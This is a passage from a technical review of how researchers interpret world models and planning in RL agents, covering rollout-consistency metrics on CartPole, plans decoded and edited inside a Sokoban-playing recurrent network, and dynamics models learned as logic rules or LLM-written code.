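The sums run over all test episodes, and z̄ is the average encoded latent state at that step. Suppose there are three episodes and the latent state is a single number. The encoder gives 1, 2 and 3, while the model predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so LRC is 75 percent. A model whose predictions always match the encoder scores 100 percent at every horizon, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

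For the second condition, they train probes to recover each part of the true state. Success suggests the information is there but doesn't prove that every pair of states is distinct.

They first used a planner with a perfect simulator of CartPole to show that the two tests detect different faults. When they added noise only to the simulator's transitions, it predicted badly and both LRC and the reward fell, but the probes remained perfect. When they instead added noise only to the encoding, LRC collapsed, but the probes stayed accurate and the reward could stay high.

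### High rewards with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three world models on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher. Their version of CartPole is harder than the balancing task used with MuZero, because the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up by moving the cart. Five numbers describe the true state: the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity.

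DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct images. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, with a regulariser that prevents collapse. A separate planner then uses the trained model to search for actions that reach a goal. Each model had four training runs on the true state and four on images.

The table gives LRC after 10 steps and the reward (maximum 1,000) on CartPole. The rewards from images for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 come from *world2vec*, a follow-up by the same group (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026). The other figures are from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider.

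| Model | LRC, true state | LRC, images | Reward, true state | Reward, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 871 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 878 | 894 |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 757 | 151 |

With images as input, the two agents trained on rewards solved the task even though their rollouts went wrong within 10 steps. LeWM's short rollouts were much better, but it failed the task. A model solved the task and kept its rollouts accurate for longer only when its input was the true state. With that input, LeWM's LRC was still 99.9 percent after 30 steps.

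Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that agents trained on rewards can learn shortcuts for the task, or that their policy and value networks make up for errors in the dynamics model. DreamerV3's actor can also adjust its actions with each new image, without predicting 30 steps ahead.

The test may be somewhat unfair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, because its episodes used random actions and these agents had learned from their own play. Random actions made up half of LeWM's training data. Unfamiliar actions can't explain the whole result, though, because versions of the two agents that received the true state scored above 95 percent on the same kind of test.

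The planner's scoring probably doesn't explain LeWM's low reward. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang warn that models of this kind can look worse than they are when the planner scores only the last state of each plan, because it carries out only the first part of the plan before making a new one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this by adding up the distance to the goal at every step and measuring it in decoded physical quantities. With this kind of scoring, the version of LeWM that received the true state reached 757. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also point out that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accurate short rollouts aren't enough to plan it.

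A high LRC on random actions also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for the actions a planner considers. On Reacher, Schmidt and colleagues trained one copy of LeWM on their own data and another on the data released with the original model. The first had an LRC of 95.2 percent after one second but reached only 14.7 percent of nearby goals. The second had an LRC of 0 on the same test but reached 81.6 percent. They think the planner steered the first copy into states that were rare in its random training data. Similarly, He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was least accurate for actions the policy rarely chose.

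Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence that all latent world models fail this way. They chose simple, deterministic environments where they could compare every prediction with the true state. They leave open what happens in environments that involve chance, hide part of the state or have many more dimensions, but they reason that a model that can't learn the dynamics of a cart and a pole is unlikely to learn those of a more complex system.

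### The missing velocities

To find out what the models lacked, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider looked at positions and velocities separately. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For positions and angles, the error was between 0 and 7 percent in most cases, and models that received images did nearly as well as those that received the true state. For velocities, it was between 3 and 22 percent, and the models that received images were clearly worse. Probing only for positions, as Zhang did in the Atari games, would have missed most of this difference.

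A single image doesn't show velocity, so a model has to infer it from several. To test whether this was the problem, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the CartPole models with the true velocities added to the images. They supplied these only while the model was encoding observations, so it still had to predict how the velocities would change during a rollout. As a further check, they trained some models on one image at a time instead of three.

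| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | One image | 27.7% | 130.6% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images and velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWM | One image | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| LeWM | Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| LeWM | Three images and velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |

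The velocities made TD-MPC2's rollouts far more accurate. They didn't help DreamerV3, whose velocity error barely changed and whose LRC at 10 steps fell. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this is partly because DreamerV3's encoder received the velocities but the part that predicts the next latent state didn't, which may have created a mismatch.

LRC needs a second test beside it because it compares a model's predictions with the model's own encodings, so it doesn't penalise a model for failing to predict something that its encoder leaves out. With one image, LeWM's latent state contained no usable information about velocity, yet its LRC was 79.4 percent.

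More accurate velocities didn't bring higher rewards. The clearest comparison is between models given one image and the true velocities. After 30 steps, TD-MPC2's LRC was only 5 percent but its reward was 865, while LeWM's LRC was 94.4 percent and its reward was 195.

The largest velocity errors occurred when the cart or the pole was moving fast, which is when a small mistake most affects the next prediction. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that researchers too often blame long-range failures on accumulated error without asking what kind of error accumulates. They propose that world models tend to predict motion without properly modelling the forces that change it. If so, a rollout could look smooth and plausible but show the wrong response to a push.

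### The same predictions in other coordinates

A faithful model can still be hard to read, because neither of the two conditions determines what the individual numbers in a latent state mean. Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v, and the agent can give it a push a. One step later,

p′ = p + v and v′ = v + a

A network could instead store the sum m = p + v and the difference n = p − v. Its dynamics would then be

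m′ = 1.5m − 0.5n + a and n′ = 0.5m + 0.5n − a

Starting from position 2 and velocity 1, the two models give these rollouts:

| Step | p | v | m | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After a push of 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| After no push | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

In every row, the position is (m + n)/2 and the velocity is (m − n)/2. The second model therefore makes the same predictions about the cart, but neither m nor n is a position or a velocity. For example, m is 3 both for a cart at position 2 with velocity 1 and for a cart at position 0 with velocity 3.

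The same trick works for any invertible map T, meaning one that can be undone. Replace each latent state z with T(z), and replace the dynamics model f̂ with a new one that undoes the map, predicts the next state and applies the map again:

new f̂(z, a) = T( f̂(T⁻¹(z), a) )

If an invertible map transforms a model's latent state and the networks that read the state undo the map first, every predicted reward, image and action stays the same. So if the original model was faithful, the transformed one is too. Even complete knowledge of a model's predictions isn't enough to tell what, say, its third latent number stands for.

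Each physical quantity is a weighted sum of m and n, so a linear probe can recover it. A linear probe would fail for some other invertible maps. If the network stored k = n + m² in place of n, the position would be (m + k − m²)/2, which is not a weighted sum of m and k, though a suitable nonlinear probe could still recover it. Zhang's finding that IRIS and DIAMOND store positions almost linearly is therefore informative about these two networks, since the task didn't require them to.

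The choice of coordinates also affects LRC when the predictions are imperfect. For example, if a latent state has two numbers with equal variance, and the model predicts the first perfectly but always predicts the average for the second, LRC is 50 percent. If the encoder made the first number ten times as large, that number would account for 100 of every 101 units of variance, and LRC would rise to 99 percent with no change in what the model can predict. The LRC scores of different models are therefore only roughly comparable.

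Schmidt and colleagues report a case where this may matter. Their model, world2vec, predicts the rate at which the latent state changes and trains on rollouts of up to 40 steps instead of one. On CartPole from images, one version had an LRC of 97.7 percent after one second. The predicted latent state was closer to the correct future observation than to any of 512 others in only 39 percent of cases. The model earned a reward of 232, so it failed the task, although it solved Pendulum and Reacher.

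In principle, a network can learn equally good dynamics in any coordinates, but in practice some are much harder to learn from. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWM the five true numbers for CartPole after passing them through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible network. This mixing keeps all the information, including the velocities, and an encoder could recover the original numbers by undoing it. LRC and reward both fell as the number of layers increased. LeWM solved the task with no mixing or one layer, and failed with two or three. Since no information was missing, the failures must have come from the training method. World2vec handled the mixing better, and Schmidt and colleagues report rewards of about 700 even with five layers.

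Because so many coordinates are possible, two training runs of the same method may end up with different ones. Schmidt and colleagues measured this by encoding the same observations with two separately trained copies of a model, then fitting a linear map plus a constant from one set of latent states to the other. Averaged over the three environments, the R² was 43.4 percent for DreamerV3, 87.5 percent for TD-MPC2 and 99.5 percent for LeWM. A probe fitted to one copy of DreamerV3 might therefore be useless on another, even after a linear adjustment, while one fitted to LeWM should transfer well. LeWM had the most consistent latent states but the worst rewards, so agreement between copies doesn't make a model accurate.

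Writing the dynamics as equations doesn't determine the coordinates either. For a set of 71 chaotic systems, Schmidt and colleagues had world2vec express its dynamics as polynomials, so that a person could read every term. Each training run produced equations in its own variables, so the researchers had to convert them to a common set before comparing them. To present one system's equations in its familiar physical variables, they also fitted a map from the latent states to the true states, which required already knowing the true states.

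## Tracing a plan through a network that plays Sokoban

Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It has no options, and it learns without an explicit dynamics model because it isn't trained to predict the next state. It is relevant here because it still forms an internal plan. Researchers have read that plan from the network's activations and partly reverse-engineered the weights that build it, which goes further than probing a world model for positions and velocities.

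In Sokoban, the agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible to finish.

The DRC network that most of this work examines has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The layers are convolutional, so each square's new value depends on the values in a small patch around it, and the same weights apply everywhere on the board. The layers also carry information over from earlier moves. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. A final part then turns the result into an action.

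Guez and colleagues, who introduced DRC in 2019, found that it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first. An agent that plans could use that time to improve its plan, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might also work better with more computation, so this behaviour alone doesn't show whether DRC plans.

### Two questions for every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They chose two concepts to look for:

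- **Agent direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- **Box direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Suppose the agent is going to push a box from the second square of a row to the fourth. The box direction is then "right" for the second and third squares, and "never" for the fourth if the box stays there. Nobody can fill in these labels until the episode is over, so if a probe can find them in the activations at the start, those activations contain a prediction of the agent's future behaviour.

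Each probe was linear and received the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Most squares are "never" for both concepts, so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes with macro F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of squares with that answer that it finds. Macro F1 averages the five F1 scores, so the rare directions count as much as "never". The table gives averages of their figures for the five answers, from the best layer in each case.

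| Input to the probe | Agent direction | Box direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations in a three-by-three patch | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square contains almost no information about where a box will go. Comparing patch sizes is more informative. Including the neighbouring squares doubles the score from the raw board but barely changes the score from the activations, so the network must already have gathered the relevant information at the square itself. Bush and colleagues found the same pattern with patches of up to seven by seven squares.

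They also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they did only a little better than probes on the raw board. This suggests that the plan is stored more as moves tied to particular squares than as a list of moves in order.

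### Arrows that grow and change

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows after each tick and found that they formed chains. Some chains grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the chains for two boxes initially led to the same target. One box couldn't reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the other box's chain led to a different one. Bush and colleagues say this resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, in which a program explores from the start and the goal at the same time.

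These pictures are selected examples from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, but a measurement over 1,000 ordinary episodes also supports the general idea. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan became better at predicting what the agent later did. The agent's ability to solve more levels with extra time also appeared at about the same stage of training as the concepts.

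The network planned routes from boxes to targets even when Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board. In some of these levels, the plan disappeared many steps later, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited the activations g at a square by adding the probe's vector w for the answer they wanted:

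g′ = g + w

The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were paths for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were paths for a box. As a control, which Zhang's experiment on IRIS lacked, the researchers repeated the test with random vectors of similar length.

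| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. Their success rates varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path, so some sets must have diverted the agent most of the time. The agent had only two routes, so anything that disrupted the short one may have sent it down the other. The clearest result is therefore for the box's path in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked and the probe's vectors worked four times in five.

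Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a DRC network they had trained themselves. They adapted their probe design from Bush and colleagues, so the concepts they probed for were not independent of that work. On difficult levels from a standard collection, their probe predicted more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

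They then edited the plan at a single square and checked whether the next move there changed as intended. For boxes, this worked 49.3 percent of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have ruined the level, which the network seemed to resist. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. For the agent's own direction, the figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 percent.

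That is far below the success rates of more than 90 percent that Bush and colleagues reported for the agent's path. Bush and colleagues edited the whole short route in levels with a convenient alternative, and reapplied the edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit. When they stopped intervening, the network usually computed a better plan and followed it.

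### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. They argue that this gives the network time to finish its plan before it does something irreversible, even though every step carries a penalty.

They found 13,702 such cycles in levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 of 51 percent when a cycle began, compared with 68 percent at matching moments outside cycles. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during the cycle, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

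Interventions support the same conclusion. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first six steps, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with standing still for the same number of steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had originally for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total time spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed.

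The researchers acknowledge that some cycles are probably accidental, but the decoded plan shows a purpose behind behaviour that would otherwise look like confusion.

### Plans in single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, re-examined the network from the 2024 study and found that they could now read the plan without probes, because much of it was visible in individual channels. Many channels represent the board shifted by one or two squares, so they corrected for this and then inspected all 96 channels by hand.

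| What the channel shows | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent movements in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups path channels. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. If the first has to go right and the second down, a long-term channel stores the second box's move until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes it over.

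To check that the path channels carry the plan from one moment to the next, the researchers set the channels' previous values to zero but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

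Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's behaviour. Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for edits made using the probe. Edits to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent using the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the lower success rate of these direct edits by noting that the agent-movement channels affect the agent's moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations. They think the probes did worse because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels for the next move worked about 99 percent of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this reveals little about planning.

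### Weights that extend a path

Once researchers knew what the channels stood for, they could interpret some of the weights between them. In a convolutional layer, these weights form small grids called kernels, which determine how an activation at one square affects the squares around it.

A forward extension kernel in a box-right channel takes activation at one square and adds activation to the square on its right. A box that moves right from the first square arrives at the second, so the kernel extends the path by another move right. A backward kernel adds activation to the square on the left, so a path can grow from a target toward a box. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

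These kernels contain part of the game's transition rule, that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. The table for the one-door grid needed a separate entry for each move in each cell, but a convolutional network can store this rule once and apply it in every cell. Richens and colleagues' theorem left open whether an agent plans with the information about dynamics in its behaviour. In the Sokoban network, the researchers found some of that information in the weights and could watch the network use it.

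Paths stop at walls, boxes and targets because these squares add negative values to the path channels, which cancel the extension there. If a path runs into a dead end, the same kernels spread the negative value back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where a path ran into a wall. When they made the negative activations at the wall positive, the network's plan went straight through it. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same kind of change stopped the network from erasing a path in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as settling conflicts between directions.

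### One box and two equally good routes

One of the paper's examples shows how the network settles such a conflict. A box can reach a target below it and to its right by going down first or right first. In this simplified diagram of the example, D or R on a square shows which way a box there would be pushed, and T is the target.

```
both routes            after the choice

D/R   R    D           D    .    .
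D     .    D           D    .    .
R     R    T           R    R    T
```

1. **Starting the paths.** The encoder detects the colours of the box and the target and activates squares next to them. By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's own square.
2. **Extending them.** Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen each path and the turning kernels take it round the corner. Negative values at the target stop it from going further.
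3. **Choosing.** The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, while each one reinforces itself. By the sixth tick, "down" has won on the box's square and the other route fades.
4. **Moving the agent.** To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it. An agent-down channel copies the box's path one square higher, and other agent channels extend a path to that position.
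5. **Acting.** Another set of channels picks out the planned move at the square where the agent is standing. The network spreads that signal across a whole channel, and the final part turns it into an action. After each move, the new image of the board erases the step that the agent has just completed.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small difference can decide the third step. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5. On each round, a channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus the other channel's old value, with a minimum of zero. After one round the values are 0.4 and 0.15, and after two they are 0.45 and 0. The real computation is more complicated, but there too each channel reinforces itself and suppresses the other. In a similar level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels that connect "down" and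 "right".

In this level, "down" wins over "right" only because the network's weights happen to reinforce it more strongly. A person who saw just the finished plan might have invented a strategic reason for the choice.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the kernels need fewer ticks to complete it, although this behavior could easily suggest that the network compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues put two partly built paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path had two squares missing, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long path had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The experiment used only one specially designed level, but it revealed a preference that ordinary play would have hidden.

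### How much of the behaviour this explains

The account covers every stage from the image of the board to the chosen move, but not every part of each stage. Twenty-one channels have no label, and some labels are tentative, such as "some box-left-moves?". The researchers also used a simple formula to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the moves that the agent later made. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.40 for unlabelled ones. The researchers regard these as minimum figures because the formula can't represent rejected plans or gradual changes.

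The clean pictures of kernels are averages. When the researchers displayed individual box-down kernels, many matched the ideal pattern but most did not, although they say the differences were usually small, such as an extra square or a shift to one side. They also left out the cell state, which is part of the network's memory, because they judged that it had little effect, but replacing its value at the start of each step with an average reduced performance by 21 percent.

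Two kinds of behaviour remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first to save steps, and nobody knows how the network decides when to switch. It also sometimes picks a different plan after an apparently irrelevant change, such as moving its starting position by one square.

It is also unclear whether the network searches in the usual sense. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best, because they had found neither simultaneous plans nor a value for each one. The example with two routes shows simultaneous plans, but the values are still missing, at least as a total for each complete route, because the competition is between activations at individual squares. The 2025 paper compares these activations to action values and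 calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether that term fits depends on how much the growth, pruning and competition of paths counts as evaluation.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to repair a failure. The network had trained only on small boards, and on larger ones its paths faded before they reached the target. In a zigzag corridor, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide. The researchers multiplied by 1.2 the weights that update and maintain the hidden state (the activations of all 96 channels). Without retraining, the network then succeeded on zigzag boards up to 25 squares wide. Scaling only some of these weights, such as the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 could trap the plan in a loop on a much larger board.

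They also examined four more DRC networks trained from different random starting points. All four had short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition between directions. The solution is therefore not specific to one training run, but all these networks had the same architecture and played the same game.

### A small circuit that is still opaque

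In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched DreamerV3, the agent whose world model can turn its latent states back into pictures, for a circuit that stores information in memory and later acts on it. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular function.

The extraction method is differentiable, so it can use gradients to choose which weights to keep. The result is a binary mask that multiplies each weight by 1 or 0. Methods of this kind typically give every weight an adjustable score, train the scores so that the network still performs well with as few weights as possible, and then round each score to 1 or 0. Sobotka found circuits that kept full performance on the task with as little as 0.16 percent of the original parameters.

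In a network with 10 million parameters, that would leave 16,000. The mask shows which weights are enough to do the task, but not what any of them stand for or how they turn a memory into an action. Taufeeque and colleagues could say that one kernel extends a path to the right and predict what would happen if they changed the values at a wall. Someone would have to interpret the 16,000 remaining weights before using them to make that kind of prediction.

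The mask may not describe what the full network was doing. Sobotka reports that applying these circuits as masks to undertrained versions of the agent improved their performance, so removing weights can change what a network does as well as reveal it. The training that selects the mask could find a subnetwork that solves the task in a way the original network did not, and two different masks might both work.

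Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90 percent. This is good evidence that the circuits contain weights that affect its behaviour. However, the edits were gradient-based, so an optimiser could find the right change without anyone understanding the circuit.

### Why Sokoban was easier

The most important advantage was that the network's structure suited the game. A push affects only a few neighbouring squares, and a convolutional layer updates each square from its neighbours. The network could therefore store its plan in a grid matching the board, and researchers knew where to look for each part of it. Bush and colleagues expect this to hold for some Atari agents with convolutional networks, but not for agents that control simulated robots with fully connected layers. A number's position in DreamerV3's memory vector doesn't correspond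 to a place in the maze.

Repeated ticks seem to have been less important. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a DRC network with nine layers and a single tick, and in a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory. In the ResNet, the plan developed from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. The probes for box directions improved until about the 10th layer and those for the agent's directions until about the 16th, so the network seems to compute where the boxes should go before it computes how the agent should get behind them. All of these networks were convolutional, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without the grid.

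Researchers also knew what a Sokoban plan would have to contain. There are only four directions, the whole board is visible, and the agent's later moves supply a correct label for every square. Even so, they had to start by guessing, and the guess about a list of future moves was wrong. For Breakout, Bush and colleagues suggest probing for the bricks that an agent intends to remove with its next 10 hits, but they haven't tried it. It is much harder to say in advance what parts a walking robot's plan would have. If every probe failed, the agent might have no plan, or its plan might have parts that nobody had thought to look for.

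The plan was also easier to read because it lined up with individual channels. A network could in principle spread the same information over combinations of numbers, as the cart example did with position and velocity. The layers of a DRC network multiply their channels together number by number, so such mixing would usually change the result, which may partly explain why the network kept each direction separate. The encoder doesn't multiply channels this way, and its individual weights were unreadable. Taufeeque and colleagues could see that it responded to boxes and targets only after they combined its layers with the next set of weights into a single kernel.

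This work was manageable because the network is small. It has about 1.29 million parameters, and a few people could look at all 96 channels. So far, researchers have worked out only parts of how larger game-playing networks work. For example, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess network looks a few moves ahead, but Taufeeque and colleagues note that such work covers particular mechanisms rather than the whole learned algorithm.

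Size may be the easiest of these obstacles to reduce, because a computer can do some of the labelling. To study their four additional networks, Taufeeque and colleagues automatically scored each channel by how well it predicted moves in each direction. On the network they had labelled by hand, this method identified the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7 percent. But the method compares activations at known squares with moves in known directions, so it would be of little use for an agent whose plan has neither squares nor directions.

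## Dynamics models written as rules or programs

The Sokoban network stores the rule that a push moves a box one square, but researchers had to analyze its weights to find it. In a dynamics model written as logical rules or program code, a person can read such a rule directly. People used to write these models by hand. Agents can now learn them from experience, either by searching for logical rules that fit that experience or by having a language model write code and correct it.

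### Learning the rule for a locked door

Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, trained an agent to reach a target room on a map of 16 rooms. Coloured locks block some of the corridors, and each lock needs a key of the same colour. As in SDRL, neural networks learn the skills, here moving to a particular room, and a higher level chooses which room to go to next. SDRL needed a person to describe what each skill does. Xu and Fekri's agent learns this through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. One of its rules is:

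```
ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X,Y), Lock(X,Y,C), hasKeyColor(C)
```

The rule's conditions are to the right of the arrow. The robot will reach room Y if it is in room X and heads for room Y, a lock of colour C separates the rooms, and the robot has a key of colour C. Because X, Y and C are variables, the rule covers every lock on the map.

The agent starts from the most general rule, ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X,Y), which predicts that the robot reaches any room it heads for. It looks for new rules only when the current ones fail to predict something that happened. It might arrive at the rule for locks like this:

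1. The robot heads for a room behind a solid wall and fails. The agent narrows the general rule by adding Connect(X,Y), which is true when an open corridor joins the two rooms.
2. The robot gets through a lock with the right key. The narrowed rule didn't predict this, so the agent returns to the general rule and adds Lock(X,Y,C).
3. The robot tries another lock without a key and fails, so the agent adds hasKeyColor(C).

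The agent generates many candidate rules by adding predicates or swapping variables, then uses gradient descent to give more weight to those that fit its records. A failed attempt can be misleading because the skill may be poorly trained, so the agent tries each skill several times and counts one success as enough.

A second set of rules describes the effects of actions. For example, entering a room that contains a key gives the robot that key. In every other episode, the higher level uses both sets of rules to predict the result of each choice, and the agent learns from the prediction as if it had made the move.

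Xu and Fekri report that this agent needed about 40 percent less experience than hierarchical DQN and about 30 percent less than SDRL. They removed SDRL's hand-written knowledge of transitions for this comparison, so the 30 percent figure doesn't measure learned rules against rules written by a person. The learned rules also carried over to new maps. On a larger map with a lock that led to a dead end, the agent succeeded within 100 episodes, while hierarchical DQN hadn't succeeded after 200.

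A human expert supplied all the predicates, and the environment reported which of them were true at every step. Xu and Fekri treat the rules as readable because they are logical rules, but didn't test whether people understood them. A reader can spot at least one omission. The robot can hold only one key at a time, but none of the published rules covers what happens to the first key when the robot picks up a second.

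### Proposing, testing and repairing a program

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, replaced the search for rules with a language model, GPT-4, that writes the dynamics model as a Python function. An ordinary planner chooses actions by simulating the game with this function, rather than by asking GPT-4 to predict what will happen.

Suppose the agent has explored part of the one-door grid and the language model proposes this function:

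```
def step(row, col, action):
    new_row, new_col = row, col
    if action == "north": new_row = row - 1
    if action == "south": new_row = row + 1
    if action == "west":  new_col = col - 1
    if action == "east":  new_col = col + 1
    if not (1 <= new_row <= 3 and 1 <= new_col <= 7):
        return row, col
    return new_row, new_col
```

From (2,3), the cell beside the door, the function predicts that a step east leads to (2,4). The agent's records agree. From (1,3), in the row above, it predicts that a step east leads to (1,4). But the wall is there, and the records show that the agent stayed at (1,3). The system sends this mismatch back to the language model, which might add two lines before the last one:

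```
    if new_col == 4 and new_row != 2:
        return row, col
```

The original function was wrong about 6 of the grid's 72 transitions, and this repair corrects all of them. If the language model had instead added only a special case for going east from (1,3), it would have fixed the recorded mistake but left the other five. Both repairs would pass the test if the agent had never bumped into the wall anywhere else.

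Repairs often fail, so WorldCoder keeps every version of the program and chooses which one to repair next. For each version, it estimates the chance that another repair will succeed, starting from the share of records that the version explains. With Tang and colleagues' settings, a program that explains 60 percent of the records starts at about 0.57, and one that explains 50 percent starts at 0.50. After two failed repairs, the first program's estimate falls to 0.44, so the system becomes more likely to try the second. It stops after 50 rounds if no version fits all the records.

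WorldCoder also requires the program to contain some way of earning a reward, even before the agent has earned one. If the task is to open a door with a key, the language model may write a reward for touching the key. This gives the agent something to try, and it can correct the guess later. Until then, a reader needs the agent's records to tell the guess from rules supported by evidence, because they look the same in the code.

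Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on Sokoban and other grid worlds. It learned from much less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which took more than a million steps to learn Sokoban with two boxes. WorldCoder needed less experience partly because GPT-4 had already learned about Sokoban in training. That knowledge wasn't enough on its own, since a language model choosing moves directly couldn't play the game effectively.

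### Hundreds of small programs for Atari

WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a slippery floor makes one move in three fail, the records will contain two results for the same move from the same state, and no deterministic program can fit both. WorldCoder also has to find a single program that describes the whole environment, which becomes harder as the environment gets more complicated.

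Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, dealt with both problems by having a language model write hundreds of small programs. One might cover how the player moves left on a platform, and another what happens when the player touches a skull. Each program gives a probability p to every possible next value of a quantity, such as the player's speed, and training gives the program a weight θ. The system combines them by multiplying:

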